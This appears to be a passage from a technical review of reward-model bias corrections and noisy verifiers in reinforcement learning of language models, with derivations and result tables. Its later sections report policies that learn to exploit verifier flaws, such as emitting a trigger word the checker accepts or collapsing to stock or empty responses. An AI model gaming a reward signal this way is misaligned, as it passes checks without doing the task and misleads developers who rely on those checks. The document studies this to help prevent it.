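| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
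| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged it a success. But with the larger penalty, the policy got far more factual questions wrong and sounded slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

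Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the policy dropping its hedges. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident statements, and a length penalty lowers the reward for hedging further because qualifications add words. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's preference for confidence had caused the change.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase, and higher confidence for the other 0.04. The accuracy estimate at the larger penalty is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.52. A weaker quality signal cannot fully explain the fall in accuracy, because it would have left the policy near its starting accuracy of 0.56.

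The penalties were also fixed numbers, not estimates of the reward model's length bonus. Training without a penalty lengthened the average response by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit left little room for growth. Both penalties made the average response shorter than it was before training. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer penalises length heavily, but a correction matched to the measured bonus might do less damage.

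### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues use a short construction to prove that an audit set cannot show whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere. The version here reverses one sign so that the second feature behaves like confidence.

Suppose the learned score is quality + length + confidence, but only quality matters. The three are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the regression gives a coefficient of 1 for length, and the correction subtracts length from the score. A developer then uses the corrected reward with one of four reference policies, which differ only in how length correlates with quality and confidence in their responses.

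When the length term disappears from the reward, the trained policy's average for any other feature changes by minus that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. With β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality gain with a new bias |
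| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the scores and the correction are identical in all four rows, so any statistic calculated from them is too, even if it uses the true quality of every audit response. Adding more test pairs or features to the audit set does not change this.

The proof assumes that scores and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that training reaches the exact KL-regularised optimum. It also assumes that the audit responses come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, one can reweight them to estimate the effect of mild training, as in the earlier β scan.

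This result concerns the worst case, and audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO.

The paper also proves that two measurements are enough to identify which of the four outcomes a correction produced. A developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then measures the change in true quality and in every other unwanted feature. The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by these two measurements. The method is harder to apply in practice, because the developer needs quality ratings that don't come from the reward model and can rule out substitution only for the features on the list. The definition also counts any change in another unwanted feature,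 even a decrease, so it helps to report the direction of the change as well as the label.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with evidence that it improved the trained policy's quality without introducing a new bias. Five, including the post-hoc length calibration, lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve, including the method of Zhao and colleagues, improved quality, but their developers did not measure the other features needed to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen could not be classified.

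### When length is part of quality

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user needs. Suppose responses A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and each extra hundred tokens adds one necessary fact. Their true scores are 0, 1 and 2, and an accurate reward model gives them those scores. A regression of score on length has a slope of one point per hundred tokens, and subtracting the fitted length effect gives all three responses the same score. Training then has no score differences to learn from, and the average true score stays at 1.

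A method that uses only scores and lengths cannot distinguish this case from a pure length bonus. The levelling-off that Zhao and colleagues found fits both explanations, since the first hundred tokens of an answer usually add more information than the fourth hundred. The regression on annotators' choices described earlier can distinguish the two.

Bu and others, whose work Lamparth and colleagues review, measured the harm from overcorrecting for length. They balanced the training data so that longer responses did not win more often than shorter ones. After PPO, the resulting policy won 25 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 45 per cent, as judged by GPT-4o. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, this method and another that separates length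 from quality each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

A developer can test for overcorrection by subtracting only a fraction c of the estimated bonus, which gives the reward r − c·g_i·φ_i, and training a policy at several values of c between 0 and 1. If some fraction gives better quality than no correction, removing the full bonus was an overcorrection. If every fraction makes quality worse, the feature probably carries real information about quality.

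How much length should count can also depend on the prompt, since a request for a detailed explanation justifies a long answer and a yes-or-no question does not. Bu and others built a reward model that scores length separately and learns from the prompt how much weight to give it. The judge preferred the policy trained with this model in 37 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 28 per cent. Their responses averaged 228 and 261 tokens respectively. The result comes from a single training run.

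## Noisy verifiers, where offset and scale can be calculated

Developers have to estimate a learned reward model's offset and scale from comparisons, ratings or anchors. A verifier marks each answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or running unit tests, and training uses these marks as rewards of 1 and 0. If the verifier's mistakes are random, developers can instead calculate its offset and scale from two error rates.

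### From error rates to an offset and a scale

Let r be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the verifier's mark. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a right one. If these rates depend only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer earns ρ+ on average and a right answer earns 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both cases:

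average of r̃ = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) · r.

On average, a noisy verifier multiplies the true reward by J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which statisticians call Youden's index, and adds an offset of ρ+, where ρ+ is the false positive rate and ρ− is the false negative rate. A single scale factor is exact here because a right-or-wrong reward has only one gap, between correct and incorrect answers, whereas flipped preference labels shrink different gaps by different proportions.

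*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It includes error rates that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Wrong answers therefore receive an average reward of 0.336 and right ones 0.838, so the gap between them, J, is 0.502, about half the true gap of 1. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones, so its J is 0.896.

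Training averages over many marks, as the formula does, but best-of-n does not. An offset and a positive scale factor are harmless in best-of-n when they apply to every score, but here they describe only the average effect of random mistakes. If a policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, only 22 per cent of the answers that the language-model verifier accepts are right, and drawing more drafts cannot raise that figure.

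### What group normalisation leaves

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the average mark is μ = ρ+ + Jp. Subtracting it gives

right answers: (1 − ρ−) − μ = J · (1 − p),

wrong answers: ρ+ − μ = −J · p.

After subtracting the group mean, an accurate verifier would give rewards of 1 − p for correct attempts and −p for incorrect ones. The noisy verifier multiplies both by J on average, so subtracting the mean removes the offset but not the scale error. With a KL penalty, the effective KL coefficient is β/J. Suppose the reference policy succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts at a prompt and β = 0.25. The optimal policy succeeds on 93 per cent with an accurate verifier but 65 per cent with the language-model verifier. Multiplying β by J restores the 93 per cent.

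GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the marks, which includes the verifier's noise. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the average gradient then equals the noise-free gradient multiplied by

J · σ/σ̃, with σ = √(p(1 − p)) and σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)).

For the language-model verifier and large groups, this gives:

| Success rate p | True standard deviation σ | Noisy standard deviation σ̃ | Share of GRPO's signal left |
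|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 13% |

Noise keeps σ̃ large on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so most of the extra weight that GRPO gives them disappears. Even though all prompts share the same pair of error rates, the scale error relative to noise-free GRPO therefore varies by prompt.

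### What J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's answer to a prompt is either right or wrong, and the share of wrong answers q changes at the rate

dq/dt = −η · (J/σ̃) · q² · (1 − q)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only makes this slower. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average and training has no direction. If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones and take over. A negative J reverses the ranking, so it is not a scale error, but a developer who knew about it could simply reverse the verifier's marks.

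To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems for two epochs, without a KL penalty, and flipped the results of the unit tests at random. Each figure is an average over five runs:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
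| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of training changed at zero, as predicted. It is less clear whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because all of them stopped after 1,410 steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that extra compute did not close the gap for two small Qwen models on GSM8K. However, it added compute by sampling more responses per prompt, which makes each update more precise but does not restore the factor J, so it did not directly test much longer training.

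### Runs that tolerate noise and runs that do not

Some training runs succeed despite very heavy noise. In a study by Lv and others that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent of questions flipped (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts slow learning at worst. J alone evidently does not determine how much noise a given model can tolerate.

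Losses also differ widely between models in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which flipped each response's mark independently. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on the MATH benchmark. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.7 to 35.0 per cent on GSM8K. Part of the damage may come from the training setup, which combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of epochs and no limit on how far each update could move the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the limit raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

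The effect of verifier errors also depends on whether they hit single responses or whole groups. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. When they inverted all the test results for a random 20 per cent of groups, the late validation score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free 0.890, though the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Inverting the results of 10 per cent of individual responses did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

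The average mark depends on the true reward in the same way whether marks flip independently or a whole group flips together, so the difference in their effects must come from normalisation within the group. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every normalised reward and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If a fraction f of groups is inverted, the average update is exactly 1 − 2f times the noise-free one. An inverted group of eight wrong answers still produces no update, because its marks are still all the same. If each mark instead flips independently with probability 10 per cent, 57 per cent of such groups get mixed marks, and GRPO amplifies differences that are only noise.

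### False positives and false negatives at equal J

In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, two settings had a J of 0.3, and the one with only false positives did worse, which the factor J/σ̃ explains. At a success rate of 13 per cent, a verifier whose only mistake is to reject 70 per cent of right answers accepts about 4 per cent of all answers. Its marks therefore vary little, and dividing by their standard deviation scales them up. A verifier whose only mistake is to accept 70 per cent of wrong answers accepts 74 per cent of all answers, so its marks vary much more. In large groups, the gap between the normalised rewards of right and wrong answers is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, which the experiment used, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60.

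The comparison reverses once the policy solves most problems. At a success rate of 87 per cent, false positives leave the larger gap. Rad and colleagues likewise find that, late in training, the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them.

This may be why experiments disagree about which error is worse. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more harm, which fits if its models were already solving most GSM8K problems for much of the training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that the worse error differed between two models trained on decimal sums, whose success rates rose from about 20 per cent to more than 80. Qwen3-1.7B reached 82.2 per cent with random false positives at a rate of 50 per cent, and 84.1 per cent with false negatives at the same rate.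 OLMo3-7B reached 87.4 per cent with false positives and 80.0 per cent with false negatives.

### Inverting the error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can undo the offset and the compression:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+)/J.

For the language-model verifier, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.664/0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.336/0.502 = −0.67. Right answers then average 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 = 0. This correction predates its use on language models, and *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) extends it to rewards with more than two levels, using a table of how often each true reward appears as each observed one.

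In GRPO this correction does nothing, because subtracting the mean cancels the ρ+ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true standard deviation instead. They get it by subtracting the noise's share from the variance of r̂:

σ² = Var(r̂) − ( p · ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p) · ρ+(1 − ρ+) ) / J².

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction changes the update. But if J is the same for every prompt, the correction has the same effect as multiplying β by J and taking larger steps.

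They also tried the correction with real reward models, converting the scores to right-or-wrong marks and estimating the error rates on answers of known correctness. Under Dr. GRPO, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. Under GRPO, applying r̂ while still dividing by its own standard deviation should change nothing, yet accuracy moved from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent with one reward model and from 72.4 to 73.1 with the other. Runs that are equivalent in theory can apparently differ by this much, which is a reason for caution about the smaller gains.

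The correction does not make the marks more informative. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the true reward has a variance of 0.25 and r̂ has a variance of 0.96, so estimating the average reward equally precisely takes almost four times as many samples with r̂ as with the true reward. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, J is 0.1 and the variance of r̂ is 24.75, so it takes 99 times as many samples.

Errors in the estimated rates reintroduce a scale error. If Ĵ is the estimate of J, the corrected gap is J/Ĵ instead of 1. If a developer estimates the language-model verifier's false-positive rate as 25 per cent instead of 33.6 per cent, Ĵ is 0.588 and the gap is 0.85, which hardly matters. Similar mistakes are serious when J is 0.1. For example, with a true false-positive rate of 0.4 and a false-negative rate of 0.5, estimating the false-positive rate as 0.46 makes the gap two and a half times too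 large. Estimating it as 0.52 makes Ĵ negative, so training rewards wrong answers.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that Ĵ is within a fraction δ of J, with probability at least 1 − η, if the developer checks at least

(2/(δ² · J²)) · log(4/η)

right answers and as many wrong ones (here η is the accepted chance of failure). For an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this is about 3,500 of each when J is 0.502 and 88,000 when J is 0.1. The bound is cautious, and for the language-model verifier a normal approximation gives about 550.

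A single pair of error rates may also be wrong for most prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49 per cent of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest. Dividing all rewards by the same J leaves the gap between right and wrong answers too small on hard problems. The same verifier's false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the model writing the answers got stronger. If the false-negative rate were 16 per cent throughout, J would fall from 0.52 to 0.01.

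### When the policy can trigger the error

All these calculations assume that the chance of a verifier making a mistake depends only on whether the response is right. Suppose instead that a verifier is accurate except that it accepts every response containing a certain phrase. Wrong answers with the phrase have an offset of 1, and other wrong answers have none. If 5 per cent of responses contain the phrase when training starts, J is 0.95 and the formula predicts almost no harm. But the policy can learn to use the phrase every time, which raises the false-positive rate to 1 and reduces J to 0.

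Egashira and colleagues built such errors into an accurate checker for their decimal sums. These are the shares of new problems that each model solved at the first attempt after training:

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
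| Accepts a word that tends to go with sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts a word that tends to go with a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models adopted the way of answering that usually came with the rewarded word, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise normal answers. To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, the average normalised true reward of the responses that contain it. In 51 further runs with different three-word triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually died out. Two triggers had nearly the same conditional advantage, but the run with the first (−0.14), which appeared in 5.9 per cent of responses before training, ended with a true reward of 0.89, while the run with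 the second (−0.13), which appeared in 12.8 per cent, ended with 0.02.

J at the start of training can overestimate or underestimate how well training will go. When the checker accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models were worse. In another run, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so J began close to zero. Training was slow at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. The policy can earn more reward by avoiding whatever triggers false negatives of this kind, and it can do so while still giving right answers.

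Real verifiers have shown both harmless and harmful false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak unit tests that let some faulty programs pass. In three model families, the share of false positives did not grow during training, perhaps because no single strategy exploits the gaps in many different tests. Language-model judges are easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report one run in which 94 per cent of outputs shrank to the same stock opening. They also report another study in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to responses with no content.

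Inverting the error rates cannot repair this, because it gives every accepted response the same reward, whether the checker accepted it for its answer or for the trigger. As the false-positive rate approaches 1, the correction also divides by a J close to zero. Egashira and colleagues had more success by replacing the faulty checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate checker on one step in ten was enough to lift most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. Even then, most policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers.
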